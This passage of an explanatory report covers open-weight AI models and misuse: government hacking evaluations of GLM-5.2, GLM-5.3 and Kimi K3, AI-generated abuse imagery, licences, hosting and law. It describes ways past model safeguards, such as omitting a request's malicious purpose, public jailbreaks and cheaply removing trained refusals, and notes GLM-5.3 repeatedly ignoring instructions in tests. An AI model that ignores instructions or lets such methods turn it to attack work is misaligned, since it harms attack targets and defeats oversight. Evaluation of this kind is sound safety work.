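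The gap of 4 to 7 months is for the best open model, not open models in general. On the separate tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was 5 months older. On the main network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model without the same safeguards. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would make the same jump between August and November, although AISI warns that its results don't predict this.

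An open model can also add risk by being cheaper. One full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at list prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on the tasks that both always solved. An attacker who doesn't need the best model can therefore make more attempts for the same money.

### American tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

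The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached much the same result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking. Overall, the model was closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was about 4 months behind in hacking and 6 months behind in general.

Two of CAISI's tests show that the best closed models were well ahead. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets towards a complete exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make software do something its developers meant to prevent. CTF Archive contains 285 hacking puzzles.

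| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

For these tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without their system-level safeguards, so the scores show more capability than an ordinary customer can get from those models. CAISI did not remove any model's trained refusals or test modified copies.

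GLM-5.2's refusals of hacking requests depended on whether the request was openly malicious. It refused most of 30 such requests, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI tested, though fewer than the other Chinese models. The biology figures measure how willing the models were to answer and how detailed their answers were, not whether the answers were correct.

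These results weaken the case that modifying a model raises cyber risk. A person who wants an exploit from GLM-5.2 can often avoid refusals by leaving out the malicious purpose, without modifying the model. Similarly, OpenAI found in 2025 that the original gpt-oss refused none of its cybersecurity tests. Training a model to hack better could still raise the risk, but few attackers have the skill and data to do that.

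AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It finished the attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

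On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work. The institutes called their assessment preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3 and the comparison with Mythos

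Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, Axios reported when the company announced the model in August. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that test but did less well on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

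Several outside groups have since confirmed that the model is unusually capable for an open one:

- CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on September 17.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop exploits at more than twice GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).
- The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks with several stages, and it completed 3 of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

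On September 29, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits by itself. According to Vonk's summary of the main results in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded at none.

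The ExploitBench success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%. If every attempt were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much slightly more than half the time, so the test can't show either that Mythos is better or that the models are equal. It also covers only one part of one browser, and an attack on a Chrome user normally has to get past further protections.

The near-tie may also depend on how Anthropic ran the test. In the joint British and American assessment, the leading models took full control through nearly half of the same 41 flaws, so Mythos's 13.7% success rate looks low. The two tests may have used different tools, attempt limits and definitions of success.

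A broader measure puts GLM-5.3 further behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research organisation Epoch AI, combines several tests into an index. GLM-5.3 scored as well on this index as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, so it was roughly level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos. By September, open models had evidently caught up with Mythos at building some kinds of exploits, but probably not at hacking in general.

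#### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and a finding that open release is dangerous supports its decision to restrict Mythos. Its comparison of safeguards calls for the most caution. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. But Anthropic chose the attacks and knows its own safeguards well, and other attacks might have worked on Claude.

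The finding about ability is easier to trust because CAISI, Irregular and Epoch AI also rate GLM-5.3 highly. It also doesn't obviously help Anthropic's sales, since customers learn from it that a free model can nearly match one of Anthropic's most restricted products at a valuable skill.

Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai told Reuters it had tried to limit misuse by training the model to reject malicious tasks and adding systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained refusals come with the weights. According to Vonk, removing them costs about $1,200, a small expense for a criminal group. The results for GLM-5.2 suggest that many attackers wouldn't even need to remove them.

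### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported.

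The British warning addresses parts of the marginal-risk test. The centre said that the attacks were not novel but had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. AI has therefore mostly increased the volume and speed of familiar attacks, and existing defences still work for organisations that use them. Many don't, so an agent can cause more damage with the same methods by trying them on thousands of targets.

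It is unclear how much of this addition comes from open models. The centre names them as one of two sources, but its public account doesn't give the share from each. The FBI's warning is about AI in general.

| Model the attacker used | Public evidence | Why the record may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An open model as released | The British centre lists cheap open models among attackers' tools | Nobody but the attacker sees the requests |
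| A modified open model | Thousands of models without refusals are available, but few public cases link one to a particular attack | Investigators rarely recover the model, and an attacker may not need to modify it |
| A closed model | Several detailed cases from the companies that run the models | These companies can see misuse and publish reports, so their models appear in more cases |

Anthropic has described how criminals used Claude for extortion and how attackers used it in what the company calls the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Saxe sees these cases as a preview of what people could do with GLM-5.2 on private machines, where no provider can notice a pattern or close an account. That fear is reasonable, but the attackers in these cases already got a lot of help from a closed model.

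Saxe adds that most cybercrime isn't limited by any single task. Criminals have to find victims, break in, stay hidden, move through a network and make money from what they get, and an agent could speed up many of these steps. If so, tests of exploit-building miss much of how open models could help criminals. GLM-5.2 might be useful to a fraud gang even though Mythos is far better at attacking browsers.

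Illegally resold access further complicates the comparison. Someone with a stolen account can use a closed model, or an open model on a company's servers, until the provider notices. If every open model vanished, some attackers would turn to stolen accounts, and providers would catch only some of them. The marginal harm from open models is the difference between the harm in that situation and the harm today, and there is no public estimate of it.

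### The argument from missing evidence

Lambert argued more broadly in the October 6 post about Mythos that people who feared open models had in effect made a testable prediction that current open models would cripple computer systems and cause harm on an unprecedented scale. After GLM-5.3's quiet first month, Lambert expected that prediction to fail.

The lack of reported harm is some evidence that none occurred. If GLM-5.3 had allowed amateurs to shut down power grids at will, the public would probably have noticed within weeks. The evidence is much weaker for less visible harm. Suppose criminals used an open model in 20 serious break-ins, and investigators had a 5% chance of publicly tracing each one to that model. The chance that none would be publicly traced to it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

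The software flaws of late October came next, including the one in PHP and another in GitLab, a service where companies store their code. In a second post, on October 30, Lambert also mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency firms have always suffered many hacks, so hacks of these firms are a poor indicator of new harm to society.

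The events called "Black October" added less evidence of harm than the name suggests. The publication of a software flaw shows that someone found it, and often that a fix is coming, but not whether an attacker used it or which model helped. Lambert sees the strain on response teams partly as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing software. Lambert also notes that the chaos had so far been confined to companies that run large digital products.

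In early October, Lambert could point to a quiet month. By December, British and American authorities were both describing a rise in AI-assisted attacks, and the British authorities said open models were part of it. That makes it hard to argue that open models have had no effect on cybercrime, but the rise falls short of the unprecedented damage in the prediction Lambert criticised.

### Sexual images from fine-tuned models

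For sexual images, the evidence is older and points more clearly to modified models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online, published its first major study of AI-generated images in October 2023. Offenders had posted 20,254 AI-generated images to one dark web forum in a month. Analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law.

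The IWF warned that offenders could download openly available software and generate images offline, where nobody could detect them. Some had fine-tuned image models on pictures of real victims, so that children whose abuse had ended years earlier appeared in new images.

| What the IWF counted | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Reports confirmed to contain AI-generated abuse images | 51 in 2023 | 245 in 2024 |
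| AI-generated abuse videos, first half of the year | 2 in 2024 | 1,286 in 2025 |
| AI-generated abuse videos, full year | 13 in 2024 | 3,440 in 2025 |

IWF analysts said in July 2025 that the videos appeared to come from freely available models that offenders had fine-tuned on abuse material. This is much closer to direct evidence of harm from modified open models than any evidence on hacking. The counts are a rough measure of the total because they depend on where analysts look and how well they recognise AI-generated material, and because one report can cover a single image or thousands.

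Adults are targets too. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the University of Oxford found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate particular people, 96% of which depicted women. Many had labels or descriptions showing that their makers intended them for sexual images. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since late 2022. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, because not every download leads to a sexual image and some people download several variants.

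The marginal risk is clearer here than it is for hacking. Fake sexual images existed long before these models, but making a convincing one took skill and time. A fine-tuned model lets an unskilled person make hundreds. The main technical defence against abuse images compares each uploaded file with a list of known illegal ones, so it misses newly generated images. Laws still apply to the people who make and share the images, but police have to find those people first, and investigators may spend time trying to identify a child who doesn't exist.

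Closed models can do similar damage when their safeguards are weak. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X could restrict the feature after the public outcry, but nobody can restrict a fine-tuned image model on someone's own computer, so the harm from downloaded models continues for years.

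### What defenders have gained

The marginal-risk test covers only harm, so a decision about releasing a model also has to consider its benefits. During the July 2026 break-in, for example, Hugging Face's responders turned to GLM-5.2 when commercial models' guardrails hindered their analysis, as iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* also reports.

Responders have to handle passwords, customer data and details of unrepaired flaws. If they run a model on their own servers, none of this reaches an outside company, and no provider can change or withdraw the model during an emergency. AISI lists both as benefits of open weights.

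An open model was useful in this emergency, but this is only one case. A closed model for approved security teams might have served them just as well if they had arranged access beforehand. Z.ai responds, according to Baptista and Chen, that volunteers who maintain open-source software and small security teams should also have advanced tools, without depending on a few companies that sell closed models.

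Defenders can also repair the roughly 2,400 flaws that Z.ai says it found with its own model. By the company's own figures, reported by SC Media, the flaws were spread across 269 projects, including operating systems and browsers, and some were about 40 years old. Anthropic reports more than 10,000 flaws from its restricted programme for Mythos, so defenders can get such help without anyone publishing the weights.

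#### The gap between a fix and an update

Publishing a fix can help attackers. Mozilla adds fixes to Firefox's public source code before it sends the updated browser to users. Until the update arrives, anyone who understands the fix can learn about a flaw that users still have. Security experts call this period the patch gap.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how well GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build attacks. After an initial instruction, the model needed no further help to build a website that could copy files and steal saved passwords and login cookies. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions current between September 17 and October 26, at a cost of about $1,000 each, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Each attempt took 12 to 48 hours, according to the Russian news report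 *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026).

The same approach failed against Chrome even after the researchers spent about $100,000, a hundred times the cost of a single success against Firefox. So the danger depends heavily on the software and how its makers protect it, though a better model might succeed where GLM-5.3 failed.

Skilled people could already study fixes this way, and a closed model might do the same work if its safeguards allowed it. But GLM-5.3 does it at a low price, with no provider who could interrupt the job. Ament and colleagues reported no real attacks on Firefox users.

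The researchers also alerted Mozilla to the flaw that had let the model's attacks escape Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159, which reached users on October 27.

When people use open or closed AI models to find software flaws, developers publish more fixes, and attackers can study each one. Epoch AI therefore recommends that software makers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Mozilla and other developers can do this whatever happens to GLM-5.3, whose weights are already on other people's computers.

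## Licences, hosting rules and law

A licence works best against a company that sells a product under its own name, and does much less to stop someone who downloads a model, trains away its refusals and uploads the result under a pseudonym. Websites can remove the upload and governments can regulate developers, but neither can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the main licences require

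| Licence | Limits on use | Attribution | What passes to derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | The same notice and text |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Keep existing notices and include the licence | The notices, plus a statement in each changed file |
| Llama 3.1 | A list of banned uses; companies that had over 700 million monthly users at its release need separate permission | Display "Built with Llama" | A copy of the licence, and a name that begins with "Llama" |
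| Gemma 3 | A list of banned uses | Include Google's terms | The same use limits, as an enforceable condition for later users |

Someone can remove the refusals from an MIT-licensed model such as DeepSeek-R1 without breaking the licence, as long as they keep the copyright notice. The same is true under Apache 2.0 if they mark the modified files as changed. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the contributors' patents, which matters to companies but has no bearing on misuse.

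Google's policy for Gemma 3 and Meta's policies for its later Llama models forbid attempts to get around safety measures. Google also treats a model as a Gemma derivative if someone trained it on Gemma's answers to make it perform like Gemma, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights.

Moonshot aims its licence conditions at large companies. Under Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name prominently. Kimi K3's licence also has conditions based on revenue, but they don't restrict internal use, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026). The licence's rules for companies that sell access to the model don't cover customer-facing chatbots, so most businesses outside the technology industry can use it freely.

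Even a visible breach of a licence may have no consequences. The Llama 3.1 licence requires the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek named one of its derivatives DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This seems to break the licence unless Meta privately agreed to the name, but Meta does not appear to have taken any public action.

### Enforcing a licence against an anonymous modifier

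A developer has to identify an anonymous modifier before suing them. A US court can order a website to hand over an uploader's account details, but these may not identify the uploader if they used a disposable email address. Developers therefore tend to rely on copyright takedown notices, as Meta did on GitHub after the LLaMA leak.

Under US law, a website that promptly removes material after a valid takedown notice is generally protected from liability for it. The uploader can object, but must give a name and address and accept a court's jurisdiction. The website then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues. Few anonymous uploaders will identify themselves to object, so a notice can succeed even if the developer's legal claim is weak.

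A developer's claim to copyright in model weights may well be weak. US copyright protects only works with a human author, and a federal appeals court applied this rule to an AI-generated picture in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. A program sets a model's weights, so developers would have to argue that the work has a human author because people chose the data and designed the training. No US court seems to have decided whether this is enough. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, and someone who got the weights from a third party may never have agreed to it.

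### Legal claims over leaked weights

| Claim | Whom it can reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A customer, employee or researcher who promised not to share the file | Later downloaders made no such promise |
| Trade secrets | The person who took the file, and recipients who knew or should have known about it | The weights may stop being a secret once they spread |
| Copyright | Anyone who copies or shares the file | Weights may not qualify for copyright |
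| Computer crime | An intruder who broke into the developer's systems | Prosecutors have to identify and arrest the intruder |

The trade-secret claim is strongest immediately after a theft, when few people have the file. In 2004, a California appeals court overturned an order that had stopped a man from posting a program for unscrambling DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely that it had probably lost its secrecy. A developer whose weights have been on a public torrent for weeks could face the same problem.

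Mistral might have had a contract claim against the customer whose employee leaked its miqu model, but people who found the file on Hugging Face had no contract with Mistral. Legal action therefore makes most sense in the first hours of a leak, or against a business that later builds a product on the file.

### What hosting platforms can do

Hugging Face is where most people look for open models, so its decisions about what to host can matter more than the licence. Its content policy bans material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend its uploader. Uploaders must take precautions if a model could generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terrorist material.

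The word "designed" is open to interpretation. A model without refusals will help with an attack but will also write violent fiction, so its maker can call it a general tool. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 version without refusals to users who accepted certain conditions. Other accounts also advertised models for attacks, and the makers of one said they had tested it by having it produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

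If Hugging Face decides whether to remove a model by how it is advertised, an uploader can keep it online by deleting the word "offensive" from its description. A rule based on what the model can do would be harder to evade. But Hugging Face would then have to decide how much hacking ability to allow, and the original GLM-5.3 is already very good at hacking.

Hugging Face also relies partly on users to report problems. According to its *Moderation* documentation, a report opens a public discussion on the model's page. This warns other users but may also draw attention to the model. In an earlier case, Transformer sent the company links to models for making sexual deepfakes. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some but left others.

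#### What removal achieves

Removal makes a model harder to find and stops new downloads from that page, but people may already have copies. When Civitai, another model-sharing site, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, it gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. The notice gave users more time to make copies. They organised an effort to save the models, and 404 Media found that more than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face.

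Removing a model late leaves existing copies in circulation. In November 2026, Hugging Face disabled five model files that contained a Windows trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people had already downloaded the files 2,428 times and that a copy of one was still on another service, Ollama. The uploader had labelled two of the models "uncensored", so people looking for models that don't refuse requests may also expose themselves to malware.

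Removal probably does more to limit the spread of very large models than of small adapters. People can share a 35 MB adapter through almost any file-sharing service. If GLM-5.3 has 744 billion weights, as its parent does, a full modified copy takes up 372 GB at 4 bits per weight, and few free services will host that. Users can still share it by torrent, and a skilled person can make a new version from the original.

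#### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In Nvidia's announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain open to every model builder and that users would not need Nvidia chips. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and let it harm rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

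Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, so it has a commercial reason to keep a wide choice of models on the site. It also needs US export licences for some of its chips, which could make it more willing than an independent Hugging Face to remove models that the US government dislikes. Huang's announcement mentions improvements to safety and model evaluation but no change to the content policy.

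### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on a model's provider, usually the company that develops it and makes it available in the EU under its own name. A model that generates text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ basic calculations (FLOP).

EU law exempts providers of open models from keeping technical documentation for regulators, supplying it to companies that build on the model and, if the provider is outside the EU, appointing a representative there. Providers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, change and share the model for free. MIT and Apache 2.0 should qualify, but Llama's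 licence probably doesn't, because of its user limit and banned uses.

These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Protecting an open-weight model from theft matters only until the developer releases the weights.

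#### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × weights × tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so for Qwen3-8B the estimate is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

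A third of that is about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. When Cheng and colleagues adapted this model to Cantonese, continued pretraining on 784 million tokens took about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/15,000 of the threshold. Reinforcement learning took longer, but all the work on this model took only about 600 hours of chip time. Even at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the peak speed of an H100, 600 hours would come to 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half of one per cent of the threshold.

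Cursor's Composer 2 would probably be well above its threshold, which is a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor says only about a quarter of the computing went into the Kimi base. If that share measures FLOP, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original model, or about nine times the threshold, and the total would be about four times the original's. If Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Composer 2 would therefore also exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which systemic risk is presumed.

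If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. For Qwen3-8B, this fallback would be about 17 times stricter than the estimate above. A modifier who becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has to document only the changes and the new training data.

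Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change to a model is. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals reportedly costs about $1,200, so someone who publishes a version without them would be far below the compute threshold. A company that teaches a model new languages could exceed the threshold without making the model any more dangerous.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. An amendment called the AI Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not delay the start of enforcement against model providers, as FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, told its members.

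### Duties to secure weights and report theft

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a company doesn't follow its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

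Developers covered by SB 53 must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a developer's best model and no one was known to have been injured, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule.

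Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights from models with systemic risk, within five days.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These could cover weight security, but the commitments Reuters reported include no specific duty to secure weights or report their theft.

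### The American dispute over open weights

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that performed close to the best American models at a much lower price. US officials had been considering measures against Chinese models since 2025. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* lists sanctions, security warnings and legal liability for American companies that host the models. Four days after Kimi K3's release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the model had revived efforts within the administration to impose a de facto ban.

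On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed a little later. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 signatories by August 2. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

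Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a reply published by the company that it had ever advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Council on Foreign Relations said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights as a category, and that the argument was mostly about Chinese models.

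#### Concentration of power

The signatories argue that if a few companies control the most capable models, they can set prices and terms for everyone else, and a breach or fault at one company affects all its customers. Open weights let an organisation keep its own copy and change suppliers. Users of a hosted model can lose access to it, as had already happened in June, when American export controls led Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

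Open weights spread this power only partly, though. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.5 TB, so most users will depend on a company with enough chips to run it, and many of those chips come from Nvidia. Amodei agrees that open models strengthen competition for at least some uses, but he is more worried that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so a rule about published weights would not affect that model.

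#### Attackers and defenders

The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that access to the weights lets more outside researchers find faults. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in supports the argument about defenders.

Amodei thinks wide access could just as easily favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. This is a good reason not to assume that what works for software will work in biology. It doesn't show that any current open model is dangerous enough to withhold, so Amodei wants to settle that question with tests.

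Mandatory tests would still need a pass mark. An open model would have to pass even after others had modified it, so a strict rule could stop some open releases without explicitly banning them. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, but a small company that built a very capable model would still face the full cost of compliance.

Anthropic and Nvidia both have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic's closed models compete with free ones, and the export controls Amodei favours would reduce Nvidia's chip sales to China. Huang has said that excellent open-source models "should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

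#### Releases from other countries

An American rule cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing or Paris from publishing weights. If American developers held back while others continued, users would probably turn to foreign models, and the United States would lose influence without removing the danger. This argument is persuasive for a model that adds little to what is already available, but much weaker for one well ahead of every open alternative, because others might need months to catch up and defenders could use that time.

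Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making access to the American market conditional on safety tests, which the United States could do alone. That would give foreign companies a reason to test their models, but an attacker could still download a model that had failed.

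China may also release fewer open-weight models in future. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions in July on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

#### Restricting Chinese models

Supporters of restrictions worry about dependence on China as well as attacks. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The committees compared these models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to help replace. They argue that an AI model is even harder to remove because companies can rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also cite recent breaches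 at South Korean banks, where an attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model.

The comparison with Huawei fits only partly, because a company can run downloaded weights without any connection to their developer, and Beijing can't withdraw the copy. The model may still contain political slants or, in principle, planted behaviour. A company that relies on regular new versions could also lose access to them or face stricter licences.

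As Amodei points out, stopping legitimate American businesses from using these models would do little to stop criminals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, a ban on downloadable weights would be almost impossible to enforce. The government could more easily restrict cloud companies that host the models, but people could still run them on their own machines.

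After the industry protested, the administration turned towards making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's voluntary framework for AI developers, published in August, left out open models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put Chinese developers of open models on its trade blacklist over distillation.

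In November, Trump administration officials were considering a rule that would make US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent uses Qwen. The rule would be easier to enforce than a ban, and customers could decide for themselves whether to object. But a company that buys a renamed derivative of a Chinese model may not know that it has anything to disclose.
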